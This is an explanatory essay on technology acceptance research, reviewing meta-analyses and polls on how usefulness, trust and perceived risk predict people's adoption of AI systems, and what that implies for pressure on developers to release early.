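# How user adoption pressures developers to deploy AI systems before they are trustworthy

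## What do adoption, trust and trustworthiness mean?

Technology acceptance research studies why people adopt some computer systems and not others. It developed in the 1980s, when companies were buying software that their managers and professionals then resisted using, and researchers have since applied it to online shops and chatbots. It matters for AI safety because, if people adopt AI systems mainly for their usefulness, whether or not anyone has shown those systems to be safe, a company that waits for safety evidence may lose users to one that does not.

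Suppose a claims handler at an insurance firm uses a chatbot every working day to summarise policies and draft letters, but says she does not trust it. She has never seen a safety test of it and would not know where to find one. Such regular use is common. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported on a study by the polling firm Gallup and two other organisations, in which 28 per cent of US employees said they used AI at least once a week.

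Her daily use of the chatbot is adoption. She started using it and has continued, which her employer could confirm from a log. Acceptance is her willingness to use it, which a researcher could measure with a questionnaire asking whether she means to go on using it next month. The two are only loosely related. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, followed 107 users and found that the intentions they stated after a one-hour introduction to a system correlated only 0.35 with their use of it 14 weeks later. In many studies, "use" means only what users report. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, a test with users of an email system, measured actual use instead.

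Perceived usefulness is her belief that the chatbot helps her do what she wants, which on most days is to clear her files by five o'clock. Perceived risk is her belief about how likely the harms of using it are and how bad they would be. She may worry, for instance, that it will invent an exclusion clause and she will send the letter anyway. Either belief could be wrong. Demonstrated safety is evidence from tests, audits or incident records about how often the system causes harm and how severe that harm is. Such evidence may well exist for her chatbot, but she hasn't seen any, so she bases her perceived risk on hunches, news stories and the mistakes she has caught.

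Trust is her willingness to depend on the system when it could fail her, and trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves that dependence for a given task. A system can be trustworthy before anyone has demonstrated that it is safe, because an untested chatbot may turn out to be sound. She says she doesn't trust her chatbot, and if she checks every summary against the policy, her behaviour is consistent with that. But on the afternoons when she is behind and sends the letter without reading it, she depends on the chatbot as fully as anyone who says they trust it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates the judgement that a system is worthy of trust, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour. It cites research in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed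 their minds about equally after advice from either.

### The technology acceptance model

The best-known account of how beliefs turn into use is the technology acceptance model, or TAM. Davis (1985), in *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, developed the model, and Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, supplied the questionnaire scales that researchers still use. In outline it is a path:

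ease of use → usefulness → intention → use

A system's design shapes how easy people expect it to be to use. The easier it seems, the more useful it seems, because the effort of working a tool reduces the time it saves. Perceived usefulness strengthens people's intention to use the system, and that intention leads to use. Ease also had a small direct effect on intention in the study by Davis and colleagues, though the effect subsided over the 14 weeks. Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Technology Acceptance Model*, note that usefulness can also affect use directly.

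Davis measured each of the two beliefs by asking respondents to rate six statements. The statements on usefulness include "I would find the system useful in my job" and "Using the system would improve my job performance". Those on ease of use include "Learning to operate the system would be easy for me". None of the twelve mentions error, loss or danger, and the original model has no term for perceived or demonstrated safety.

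This is because Davis and his co-authors were trying to find out how to get employees to use computers that their employers had paid for but that sat idle. According to Marikyan and Papagiannidis, the model draws on earlier research that assumed people decide whether to act by weighing the expected benefit against the effort. Effort is therefore the only drawback included in the model. That was perhaps a fair picture of what users stood to lose from a program that their employer had already chosen and installed.

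Ratings of usefulness can still partly reflect safety. If the claims handler keeps noticing that the chatbot invents clauses, she will stop believing that it improves her work, and her rating will fall. Harm that she does not notice will not change her rating, and harm to somebody else, such as a policyholder whose claim is wrongly refused, may well not change it either. Economists call harm that falls on neither the maker of a product nor its user an externality.

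The missing term also limits what anyone can conclude from TAM studies. A study whose questionnaire has no statement about safety can provide evidence that usefulness predicts intention, but it can't show whether safety does too.

### What UTAUT added

By 2003 the field had eight competing models with 32 explanatory concepts between them. In *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, including Davis, (2003) tested all eight on staff at four organisations over six months. They then merged the parts that worked into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which has four determinants, and checked it at two more organisations.

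| Determinant | What the person believes | What it acts on | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The system will help them do better at their job | Intention | "I would find the system useful in my job" |
| Effort expectancy | The system is easy to use | Intention, mainly early on | "Learning to operate the system is easy for me" |
| Social influence | People who matter to them think they should use it | Intention, mainly where use is compulsory | "People who are important to me think that I should use the system" |
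| Facilitating conditions | Equipment and support are there | Use itself | "I have the resources necessary to use the system" |

Performance expectancy and effort expectancy are close to TAM's usefulness and ease of use. Social influence and facilitating conditions are additions, and both come with restrictions. When Venkatesh and colleagues compared the older models, they found that other people's opinions had a significant direct effect on staff's intention to use a technology only where the employer required it, and that this effect faded with experience. They suggest that where use is voluntary, social influence instead changes what people believe about the technology. This matters for AI because most people who use a chatbot at home do so by choice, and if everyone they know uses it, they may come to think better of it without feeling any pressure.

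Facilitating conditions had no significant effect on people's intention to use the system, but they did affect how much people went on to use it, mainly among older workers as they gained experience. For the claims handler, these conditions would include a licence that her firm pays for and a colleague who can help when the system breaks.

The closest UTAUT came to including harm was a group of statements about anxiety. One described the fear of losing a lot of information by hitting the wrong key, and another the fear of making mistakes the user could not correct. Venkatesh and colleagues dropped the group because they found that anxiety had no direct effect on intention once effort expectancy was in the model. Fear of harm could still have a small effect, because their test had a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than an even chance of detecting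 a small one. The mistakes in those statements are also the user's own. None of the statements describes a system that misleads a user who does everything right, which is the failure people now worry about with chatbots.

The second version of TAM has a term for output quality, meaning how well people think the system does its task, and the third has one for computer anxiety, but neither has a term for harm. Other researchers have since added perceived risk and trust to models of this kind, which partly fills the gap. But a respondent's rating of risk is still a belief about the system, so collecting many ratings is no substitute for testing it.

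### How trust and trustworthiness come apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A user's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness can therefore change independently. Both also depend on the task, because people usually trust someone to do a particular thing. A chatbot may be trustworthy enough to correct a letter's grammar unsupervised, but not to explain what a policy covers. Survey answers also vary by use. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people who were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than generative AI, which produces text and images.

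In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) point to attorneys who submitted AI-generated court filings full of fictitious citations. This is the plainest example of trust without trustworthiness. The attorneys presumably trusted the text because it read like competent legal writing. They could have looked up the cases, but it is harder for users to judge the system as a whole because, according to Carson and colleagues, AI companies present their products as authoritative, disclaim liability for failures, and disclose little about the data behind them.

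The opposite case is a system that deserves to be relied on but isn't. Everett and colleagues report that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm when they see it make a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. For example, a program that screens insurance claims for fraud might make fewer errors than the staff do, but then flag a claim that any trainee would have approved. If the staff stop consulting it, the office will make more errors than before. Better engineering would not necessarily restore their trust. Studies disagree, for instance, on whether people trust a system more when its workings are easier to interpret.

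A mismatch between trust and trustworthiness is not always the user's fault. A claims handler who has checked two hundred AI summaries and found them all correct has good evidence for trusting the system, even if it turns out to be untrustworthy, just as people can have good evidence for trusting someone who later lets them down. Psychologists call the match between reliance and reliability "trust calibration". Whether everyday use improves it is an open empirical question.

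Some philosophers object to saying that people trust machines. In their view, trust between people involves an expectation of goodwill or of some commitment, and a person whose trust fails is betrayed. Machines can't betray anyone, so people merely rely on them. Defining trust as willingness to depend on a system that could fail avoids this dispute but leaves out motives. That seems right for a chatbot, but the company behind it does have motives, and Russell Hardin's theory of trustworthiness fits its situation. Hardin held that people are trustworthy when their own interest in keeping a relationship going leads them to look after the other party's interests. A developer that wants to keep its subscribers has such an interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the objection that someone can keep a relationship going while neglecting an interest that the other party does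 not know is at stake. For example, a developer could keep the claims handler as a subscriber without running a safety test, because she would notice within a day if the chatbot's drafts got worse but has no way of noticing that the test was skipped.

### The argument in five claims

The worry about early release depends on five claims. Each of them can fail separately.

1. People adopt AI systems mainly because they find them useful. This is false if most use comes from employers' orders, or from copying friends.
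2. Evidence of safety moves them little. The claims handler has seen no such evidence, which is different from having seen it and shrugged. If people change products when someone puts clear test results in front of them, the claim is wrong and the trouble is a shortage of published results.
3. So the earlier release wins users. It may win them only briefly, if they can switch at no cost to a better product that arrives six months later.
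4. So developers release before anyone has shown their systems to be safe. Fear of lawsuits or of a public scandal could outweigh the extra users. Developers might also release early for reasons that have little to do with users, such as pressure from investors, and then user demand is not the cause.
5. People then read the resulting popularity as a sign of safety. They might instead take a large user base to mean that the product is handy and cheap.

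The word "so" in the claims about early release overstates how closely developers' decisions follow from users' reasons for adopting AI. Users could be indifferent to safety evidence while the courts keep every developer cautious. Developers could also rush out systems that their users would have been happy to wait for. A questionnaire about usefulness, however well designed, can therefore support the claim about why people adopt, but it isn't evidence of what any company did.

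## Does usefulness predict adoption better than trust or risk?

The claim that people adopt AI systems mainly because they find them useful rests largely on surveys, and researchers have pooled the results of several hundred. In those surveys, perceived usefulness predicts intention to use AI much better than perceived risk does, but not clearly better than trust does. Where researchers have ranked usefulness and trust, trust has usually been the slightly stronger predictor, which complicates the idea that people adopt AI without regard to safety.

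### What the early studies found

Davis tested his questionnaire scales in two studies, with a total of 152 users and four computer programs. In the first, users' ratings of a program's usefulness correlated 0.63 with how much they said they currently used it. In the second, usefulness ratings correlated 0.85 with how much users predicted they would use the program in the future. Ease of use correlated less strongly with use in both studies, at 0.45 and 0.59.

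Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the two measures have in common. Ratings of a program's usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much people said they used it, so they accounted for about 40 per cent of the differences in reported use. Other things, including careless answers, made up the remaining 60 per cent. Ease of use had a correlation of 0.45, so it accounted for only about 20 per cent, half as much as usefulness.

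These correlations don't show what causes what. People who think a program is useful may use it more, but people who use it a lot may also discover more uses for it. Davis also didn't observe anyone's behaviour in these studies. Someone who has just agreed six times that a program helps her work would seem inconsistent if she then predicted that she wouldn't use it, which may partly explain a correlation as high as 0.85.

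Davis and colleagues asked their 107 users what they intended to do after an hour with the software, then measured their later use. The correlation between the two was 0.35, which accounts for only 12 per cent of the variation in use. By the end of the 14 weeks, the correlation between intention and use had risen to 0.63, or 40 per cent of the variation. Perceived usefulness then accounted for more than half of the variation in intention, while people's sense of what others expected of them had no effect. Since intentions after an hour predicted use only weakly, an AI company should probably not make much of the enthusiasm of people who have just tried a demonstration.

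### What pooled studies of AI found

A sample of 107 people can give a misleading result by chance, so researchers combine studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and usually gives larger samples more weight. *A meta-analysis of the technology acceptance model* (King and He, 2006) combined 88 studies. Another meta-analysis, *Technology acceptance*, covered 569 findings from 95 studies. Both are mainly of historical interest because they date from well before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

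Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2023), in *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence?*, reviewed 60 studies of AI, with 58,179 participants in total, and tabulated the findings without averaging them. Usefulness predicted acceptance in several industries, but so did trust and people's general attitude to the technology. One of the studies asked people about AI in Christian education. Most accepted it. Those who did not were all Christians, and they doubted that a device could convey the spiritual side of their religion, a doubt that was partly about usefulness.

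A review of this kind can show that a factor often matters, but not how much. The most relevant meta-analyses for estimating the size of the effect are two on generative AI. *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 27 studies. Performance expectancy, UTAUT's name for usefulness, had a correlation of 0.389 with students' intention to use the technology, which accounts for 15 per cent of the variation in intention. Attitude had a stronger correlation of 0.576, which accounts for 33 per cent. People who like a chatbot would be expected to intend to use it, however, and the correlation does not explain why they like it. Diao and colleagues also counted trust as part of attitude, so their averages do not allow a comparison between trust and usefulness.

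The studies behind these averages differ widely. Among 108 students in Vietnam, the figure was 0.429 for usefulness and −0.057 for trust, which would suggest that trust made no difference. Among 499 students in Peru, the figure for usefulness was −0.033. Some of the spread may come from how the figures were calculated. Some studies reported only a regression coefficient, which estimates how strongly a factor goes with intention once the other factors are held constant. Diao and colleagues converted these to correlations with a rule of thumb that adds 0.05 to any coefficient that isn't negative. When factors overlap, as usefulness and attitude do, regression coefficients tend to be smaller than plain correlations, so the averages may be too low.

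Santini, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption*, found a stronger role for usefulness. They combined 30 studies of ChatGPT with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.558 with intention to use ChatGPT, compared with 0.524 for enjoyment, 0.500 for social influence and 0.489 for ease of use. What they call device credibility, meaning how trustworthy and accurate people think the output is, had the highest correlation, at 0.600. They had also wanted to include anxiety about AI and ethical concerns, but too few of the studies had measured either.

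Most surveys ask people about one system at a single moment. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) instead pooled experiments that compared people's responses to an AI and to a human doing the same task. The analysis covers 287 results from 136 studies and more than 119,000 people. On average, people responded slightly worse to the AI, by 0.15 of a standard deviation. Li and colleagues then examined which features of a system went with better or worse responses.

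Capability, the closest measure in the analysis to usefulness, had the largest positive effect. Acceptance was 0.475 of a standard deviation higher where people perceived the AI as more capable than a human at the task, though only 21 of the 287 results came from such cases. Reliability, by which Li and colleagues mean consistent results with few errors, had no detectable effect. Their estimate was −0.078, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way, so a large benefit from reliability is unlikely. They suggest this may be because a consistent system is easier to predict, but people may also suspect it of making the same mistake every time.

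Acceptance also depended on what was at stake for the user. It was lower by 0.228 for tasks that involved sensitive personal information and by 0.204 for tasks that called for moral judgement. People responded less to what was at stake for others, since Li and colleagues found no significant difference between tasks that could harm people other than the user and tasks that could not. These figures come from comparing different experiments, which differed in many ways at once. They also measure a preference between AI and a person, and the claims handler might well prefer to have an experienced colleague read the policy for her but still use the chatbot because the colleague is busy.

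### The evidence for trust

Researchers who model trust and usefulness together have mostly found that trust matters at least as much as usefulness. The clearest evidence comes from automated vehicles, where *What drives people to use automated vehicles?* added trust and perceived risk to the technology acceptance model and fitted it to data from 36 studies. Trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness, perceived risk and ease of use. Trust also came first in every subgroup, whether people were European, Asian or American, young or middle-aged, and whether the car was fully or partly self-driving.

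Usefulness remains a factor alongside trust in these studies. Gopinath and Narayanamurthy (2022), in *Early bird catches the worm! Meta-analysis of autonomous vehicles adoption*, combined 65 studies with 37,076 participants and listed usefulness, trust and safety among the critical influences on people's intention to use autonomous vehicles. Chen, Slade and colleagues (2025), in *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, found that usefulness and trust both remained significant across 107 studies, while ease of use had only a weak effect. In *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, usefulness and trust both correlated positively with intention to use.

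Doctors and other health workers gave similar answers about software that advises them on diagnosis or treatment. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Kleine, 2024) pooled 17 studies with 3,871 participants. Intention to use the software had a correlation of 0.73 with trust, 0.66 with performance expectancy and −0.21 with perceived risk, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in intention. These figures are corrected for the imprecision of questionnaires, and the uncorrected ones are 0.66, 0.59 and −0.19. The difference between trust and performance expectancy could be due to chance, because their plausible ranges overlap (0.63 to 0.82 for trust and 0.59 to 0.73 for performance expectancy). The difference between either of them and perceived risk is far too large to be chance.

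| Meta-analysis | Systems and studies | Usefulness | Trust | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues | Generative AI for students, 27 studies | 0.39 | Part of attitude (0.58) | No average |
| Santini and colleagues | ChatGPT, 30 studies | 0.56 | 0.60 (credibility) | No average |
| Kleine | Clinical decision support, 17 studies | 0.66 | 0.73 | −0.21 |
| *What drives people to use automated vehicles?* | Automated vehicles, 36 studies | Ranked second | Ranked first | Ranked third |

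When Kleine included both trust and perceived risk in a single model, trust accounted for 33 per cent of the explained variation, performance expectancy for 19 per cent and perceived risk for 2 per cent. Part of the drop to 2 per cent may be due to overlap between trust and risk, since people who trust a system presumably think it less dangerous. But that overlap can't explain the −0.21 correlation for perceived risk, which was calculated without any other factor.

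Specific worries may predict adoption better than perceived risk in general. Thompson and Mullins (2025), in *The influence of privacy concern on AI adoption*, found a correlation of −0.32 between privacy concern and AI adoption, which accounts for 10 per cent of the variation. The studies they pooled had unusually consistent results but covered only 644 people. Privacy concern is about a specific harm to the respondent, whereas a typical study of perceived risk combines that harm with the risk of malfunction and, for doctors, of being sued.

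Usefulness may increase adoption partly by increasing trust, so the two may not be competing explanations. In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies and concluded that usefulness influences acceptance indirectly. People who find AI useful come to trust and like it, and their trust and liking then predict whether they intend to use it. If so, a developer whose system was useful but not trusted would attract few users.

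Santini and colleagues assumed that the influence runs the other way. In their model, which fitted the data well, people who find ChatGPT credible come to see it as more useful, and usefulness then raises their intention to use it, both directly and by improving their attitude. The two analyses need not contradict each other, because the statistical method tests whether the data are consistent with the causal directions the researchers assumed. It usually can't show which of two opposite directions is right, especially when each person answered only once. The claims handler may have begun to trust her chatbot because its summaries saved her time, or she may have expected it to save time because she had heard it was accurate, and quite possibly both happened.

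The questionnaires also make it hard to separate trust from usefulness. Kleine gives "I believe AI could provide completely accurate diagnosis assistant service" as an example of a statement that measures trust. A doctor who agrees is also saying that the software would be useful, since she wants accurate diagnosis from it. That differs from trust as a willingness to depend on a system that could fail. But Kleine also notes that some studies define trust before first use as a belief that the system is reliable and safe. A high correlation for trust may therefore mean that people care about competence, safety, or both, and the pooled figure can't separate them. The low figure for perceived risk doesn't prove that safety hardly matters to users, because some of their concern for safety may be included in the high figure for trust.

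### Does trust matter more where failure is physical?

Trust may matter more where failure is physical and visible, which would reconcile these findings. A passenger will notice when an automated car fails and may be hurt, whereas a clause invented by a chatbot causes no physical injury and may never be discovered. If so, trust should predict adoption better than usefulness does for cars but worse for office software, and perceived risk should matter most for cars.

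The evidence only partly fits this explanation. Trust predicts adoption better than usefulness does for cars, but it is also a slightly better predictor among clinicians, even though errors in their software harm patients rather than the user and may take weeks to show. Credibility is slightly ahead of usefulness even for ChatGPT. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of iris scanning, which injures nobody, in which trust was the strongest predictor of people's intention to use it and weakened the influence of usefulness. Among clinicians, concern about privacy is also more strongly associated with lower adoption than perceived risk is, although a leak of personal data causes no physical harm and is usually invisible to the victim.

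Perceived risk doesn't reliably predict adoption of automated vehicles either. In the 36 vehicle studies, it remained significant only for Americans, for middle-aged people and for fully automated cars. A partly automated car can crash just as visibly as a fully automated one, but the person in it can still take the wheel.

That suggests another explanation, which is that trust and risk matter more when people hand over control. Chen and colleagues found that feeling a loss of control or autonomy was an important influence on whether people would adopt automated vehicles. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.335 standard deviations lower when an AI carried out a task itself than when it only gave advice. The same explanation would also apply to a doctor who can't see how the software reached its recommendation, and perhaps to a person whose data has gone to a company's servers.

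Some evidence still favours the physical reading. Kleine cites a study in which perceived risk predicted intention to use AI among surgeons and orthopaedic doctors, but not among radiologists and pathologists, who work with images and samples. Surgeons see the consequences of a bad decision more directly. But they may also feel more responsible for it, and this is a single study.

The difference may instead come from experience. Few of the people surveyed about fully automated cars had probably used one regularly, so they had little basis for judging its usefulness and may have relied on general trust. Millions of people, by contrast, had tried ChatGPT before anyone surveyed them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions about systems that differ mainly in how they fail. The closest study in the review by Kelly and colleagues is Gansser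 and Reich's survey of 21,841 people about AI for transport, the household and health. They found that one extended version of UTAUT worked for all three, which does not particularly support the idea that cars are different. For now, control seems a better explanation than physical harm, but nobody has tested it properly.

### How far can anyone rely on the surveys?

Critics of acceptance research have several complaints about its methods, and some of them bear directly on the ranking of usefulness, trust and risk.

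The most familiar objection is that people report their own behaviour, often inaccurately. Of the 60 studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, 50 relied on online surveys and questionnaires. An employee may exaggerate her use of software that her boss paid for, or play down her use of a chatbot that her boss has banned. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* measured people's actual use 15 weeks after they had stated their beliefs. The results supported the model as a tool for predicting intentions, but they also suggested that reported use may be a poor substitute for actual use.

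A related complaint is that researchers usually measure the supposed cause and effect with the same questionnaire. A respondent in a good mood may rate everything favorably, and one who wants to seem consistent will match her later answers to her earlier ones. Either habit creates a correlation where there may be little real connection. This distorts the size of the figures more than their ranking, because the same habits should also strengthen the link between trust and intention and make the link between risk and intention more negative. If the figure for perceived risk is still only −0.21 after being inflated this way, its true connection with intention may be weaker still.

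Another problem is that many studies measure intention instead of behaviour. Kelly and colleagues counted 26 uses of intention as the measure of acceptance, against seven of use behaviour and two of actual system use. Defenders of this practice reply that intention predicts use. Kleine found a correlation of 0.85 between the two among clinicians, but this rests on only three samples with 478 people. Davis and colleagues found a much weaker link when people had only an hour's experience with a system. Intention probably predicts use well among people who already know a system and poorly among newcomers. After adjusting for other differences between experiments, Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI was 0.266 standard deviations lower when researchers measured behaviour instead of attitude. People were somewhat more willing to approve of AI than to choose it over a person.

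Many researchers also recruit people who already use the technology. Kelly and colleagues mention studies of developers and users of AI, and of households that already owned AI televisions. A survey of users leaves out people who decided that a system was too dangerous to use, and those who stopped using it after a bad experience. Perceived risk mattered most to these people, so leaving them out could make risk look less important than it is. It could also weaken the measured effect of usefulness, since people who found a system useless would be missing too. A survey of the general public avoids this problem, but respondents may not know what they are rating. In 38 of the 60 studies, researchers did not give participants a definition of AI, or did not report giving one.

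One unusual objection is that the technology acceptance model may be true partly because of the English language. In *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, Gefen and Larsen (2017) tried to reproduce the model without surveying anyone. They used two collections of newspaper and magazine articles from 1998 to 2007, with 84,836 articles from the business press and 162,929 from general newspapers. The articles were unrelated to technology acceptance and had been collected because they mentioned the chief executives of large companies.

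Gefen and Larsen ran a program over the articles that places words close to each other if they tend to appear together or alongside the same other words. They then calculated how close each statement in the standard questionnaire was to every other, and treated the closeness scores as though they were survey data. Although nobody had rated any software, the statements about usefulness formed one group and the statements about ease of use another, as they do when people answer them. The links between the groups also partly matched the model's predictions.

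If "useful" and "use" appear in similar contexts in ordinary English, some of the correlation between perceived usefulness and intention to use may reflect the wording rather than the software. Statements about risk are not linked to statements about use in this way, so wording could also account for some of the lead that usefulness has over perceived risk.

Gefen and Larsen do not think this refutes the model, and present their result as praise for its careful wording. Davis had checked before his studies that people would group the statements as he intended, so a program that tracks meaning should group them the same way. Gefen and Larsen also found that answers from real people fitted the model significantly better than the newspaper data did. The model still held when they applied a statistical method they propose for removing the effect of shared wording. Their defence is fairly convincing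 evidence that the model describes something real, but it does not show how much smaller the pooled correlations for AI would be after the same correction.

Santini and colleagues and Diao and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results more often than dull ones. This makes it less likely that missing studies skewed their averages, but averaging can't remove a flaw that every study shares. Both teams also found that most of the variation between studies reflected real differences in people, places or methods rather than chance, so an average such as 0.56 may not describe any particular group of users well.

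### What "regardless of safety" can mean

Even after these discounts, people's intention to use an AI system probably varies much more with how useful they think it is than with how risky they think it is. This claim is narrower than "people adopt AI regardless of safety", which readers could interpret in at least two other ways.

A weak correlation between perceived risk and use could mean that people don't care whether a system is safe, or that they care a great deal and believe it is. The surveys can't show which, because a correlation depends on how much people differ. Suppose everyone in the claims handler's office thinks that the chatbot carries a small and tolerable risk. Their risk ratings will hardly vary, so they can't explain why some people use it every hour and others once a week. Yet all of them might stop tomorrow if they learned that it had been sending policyholders' medical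 records to strangers.

It could also mean that evidence of safety would not change what people do. The surveys can't show this either, because researchers generally did not give respondents test results or incident records. Someone who assumes that a large company would not release a dangerous product adopts it partly because she believes it is safe, even though she has seen no evidence of that. To find out whether evidence would change her choice, researchers would need to run an experiment in which they vary the evidence of safety and observe which system people choose.

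## Why do people use AI that they say they do not trust?

People who trust AI are more likely to intend to use it, yet pollsters regularly find that more people use AI than trust it. Part of this gap comes from how the questions are worded, and part from people using AI mostly for tasks where a mistake does little harm or is easy to catch. The rest is harder to excuse, because many people also rely on answers they neither trust nor check.

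### What the pollsters asked

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, which Everett and colleagues cite. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a telephone poll of Americans. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys software developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports how many use AI, and the trade magazine ADTmag (2026) reported the survey's figures on trust.

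| Survey | Who answered | Use | What "trust" meant | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,340 adults in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | 66% use AI at least every few months | "How willing are you to trust AI", by relying on its output or sharing information with it | 46% willing, 19% neither, 35% unwilling |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | 51% have used AI to research a topic | How much of the time "you can trust the information generated by AI" | 21% most or almost all of the time, 49% some of the time, 27% hardly ever |
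| Stack Overflow | More than 49,000 developers, 2025 | 79% use AI tools | Trust in the accuracy of AI tools | 33% trust it, 46% distrust it |

The most often quoted gap, between 66 and 46 per cent in the first row, is less dramatic than it looks. Only 38 per cent of respondents used AI every week. Each respondent also answered the trust question about just one of four things, chosen at random: generative AI, AI that advises doctors, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI in general. So someone who used a chatbot to plan her meals may have said only that she wouldn't trust software to choose between job applicants. This mismatch doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because only 44 per cent were willing to trust generative AI.

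The two percentages also don't show how many people use AI they distrust. If 66 per cent of respondents used AI regularly and 35 per cent were unwilling to trust it, the overlap could be as small as 1 per cent. The true share is almost certainly higher, but users were generally more trusting than non-users. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, which accounts for 23 per cent of the variation. When they asked employees about AI at work, the gap between use and trust nearly disappeared, with 58 per cent using it regularly and 53 per cent willing to trust it.

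The minimum overlap is larger in the American figures, where at least 27 per cent of adults had used AI for research while trusting its information no more than some of the time. Their limited trust may simply be accurate, since AI is sometimes wrong. When Quinnipiac University (2025) got almost the same answers a year earlier, a professor there called the low level of trust "reassuring".

Developers are the clearest case, because the survey asked them specifically about accuracy and let them say that they distrusted it. If the same people answered the questions about use and trust, at least a quarter of them used tools whose accuracy they distrusted. Use rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025. The respondents are not a random sample because, as Our World in Data points out, people who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey. The latest edition, Stack Overflow's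 *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), had 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but it asked about "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work", so its figure for use is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### An experiment on support and trust

Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the gap between trust and use with an experiment, reported in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, they surveyed 1,008 Americans using a conjoint design. In this method, which comes from market research, people rate invented products whose features vary at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes the ratings.

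The 135 possible scenarios varied in four ways. The AI was used in armed drones, general surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars or social media moderation. A human or the machine was in control, or control could pass between them. The system was right 85, 90 or 99 per cent of the time. The government, private industry or users regulated it. For each scenario they read, respondents rated on a five-point scale whether they supported this use of AI and whether they trusted it.

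Support was higher than trust in all five fields. With the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.059 for police surveillance, 0.054 for drones, 0.050 for cars, 0.047 for surgery and 0.045 for content moderation. Gaps this consistent are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, since 0.05 is a fifth of one step on the five-point scale. Even in the baseline scenario, a car under human control with the lowest accuracy, average trust was 3.1 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint. The typical respondent therefore mildly supported the technology and trusted it a little less, but did not distrust it.

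The gap between support and trust was also about as wide when a human had full control (0.052) as when the machine did (0.049). If unease about machines caused the gap, it should have widened as the machine took more control. People may find "I support this" easier to agree with than "I trust this", whatever the subject. Someone can also support police surveillance by AI without ever using it, so this part of the study is better evidence of what the public will permit than of what people will adopt.

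Accuracy made much more difference than any of these gaps. Raising it from 85 to 99 per cent increased support by 0.39 of a step and trust by 0.37.

Kreps and colleagues then ran a second experiment to find out why people support AI they don't fully trust. They randomly assigned respondents to read about AI that either assisted or replaced human judgement in drones, driverless cars or content moderation. A control group read only that advances in AI had led to new technologies. Everyone then rated their support and trust, and how far they agreed with statements giving five possible reasons for support. These were that the benefits outweigh the risks, that AI does the job more efficiently than people, that safeguards will improve, that the technology's workings are transparent, and fear of missing out, which was described as others using the technology while the respondent is left behind.

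The analysis focused on content moderation without human judgement. Among people who read about it, support was 18.5 per cent lower than in the control group and trust was 18.7 per cent lower. They were also less likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks (by 15.9 per cent), to fear missing out (13.9 per cent), to expect better safeguards in future (13.7 per cent) or to consider AI an effective substitute for people (12 per cent). Openness made no significant difference.

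These four beliefs are plausible reasons for using a technology despite doubts, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause the gap. They were associated with lower support and lower trust to nearly the same degree, so they can't explain why one is higher than the other. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their second experiment does not study the paradox directly. They also could not assign beliefs at random, so some respondents may have first decided whether they liked the technology and then agreed with the statements that fit that view.

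### How usefulness can make a technology seem safer

Psychologists call that last possibility the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a technology's risks and benefits by how much one likes it instead of considering each separately. People who like a technology rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the reverse. In reality, high risks and high benefits often go together, because few people would put up with a dangerous technology that did little for them.

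Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested the idea by giving people short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text described either the benefits or the risks of a technology as high or low. People who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks to be lower, although they had read nothing about the risks. Likewise, people who read that the risks were low tended to judge the benefits to be higher. In a companion experiment, people who had to answer quickly linked high benefit to low risk more strongly, which makes sense if they rely on their feelings when they have no time to think.

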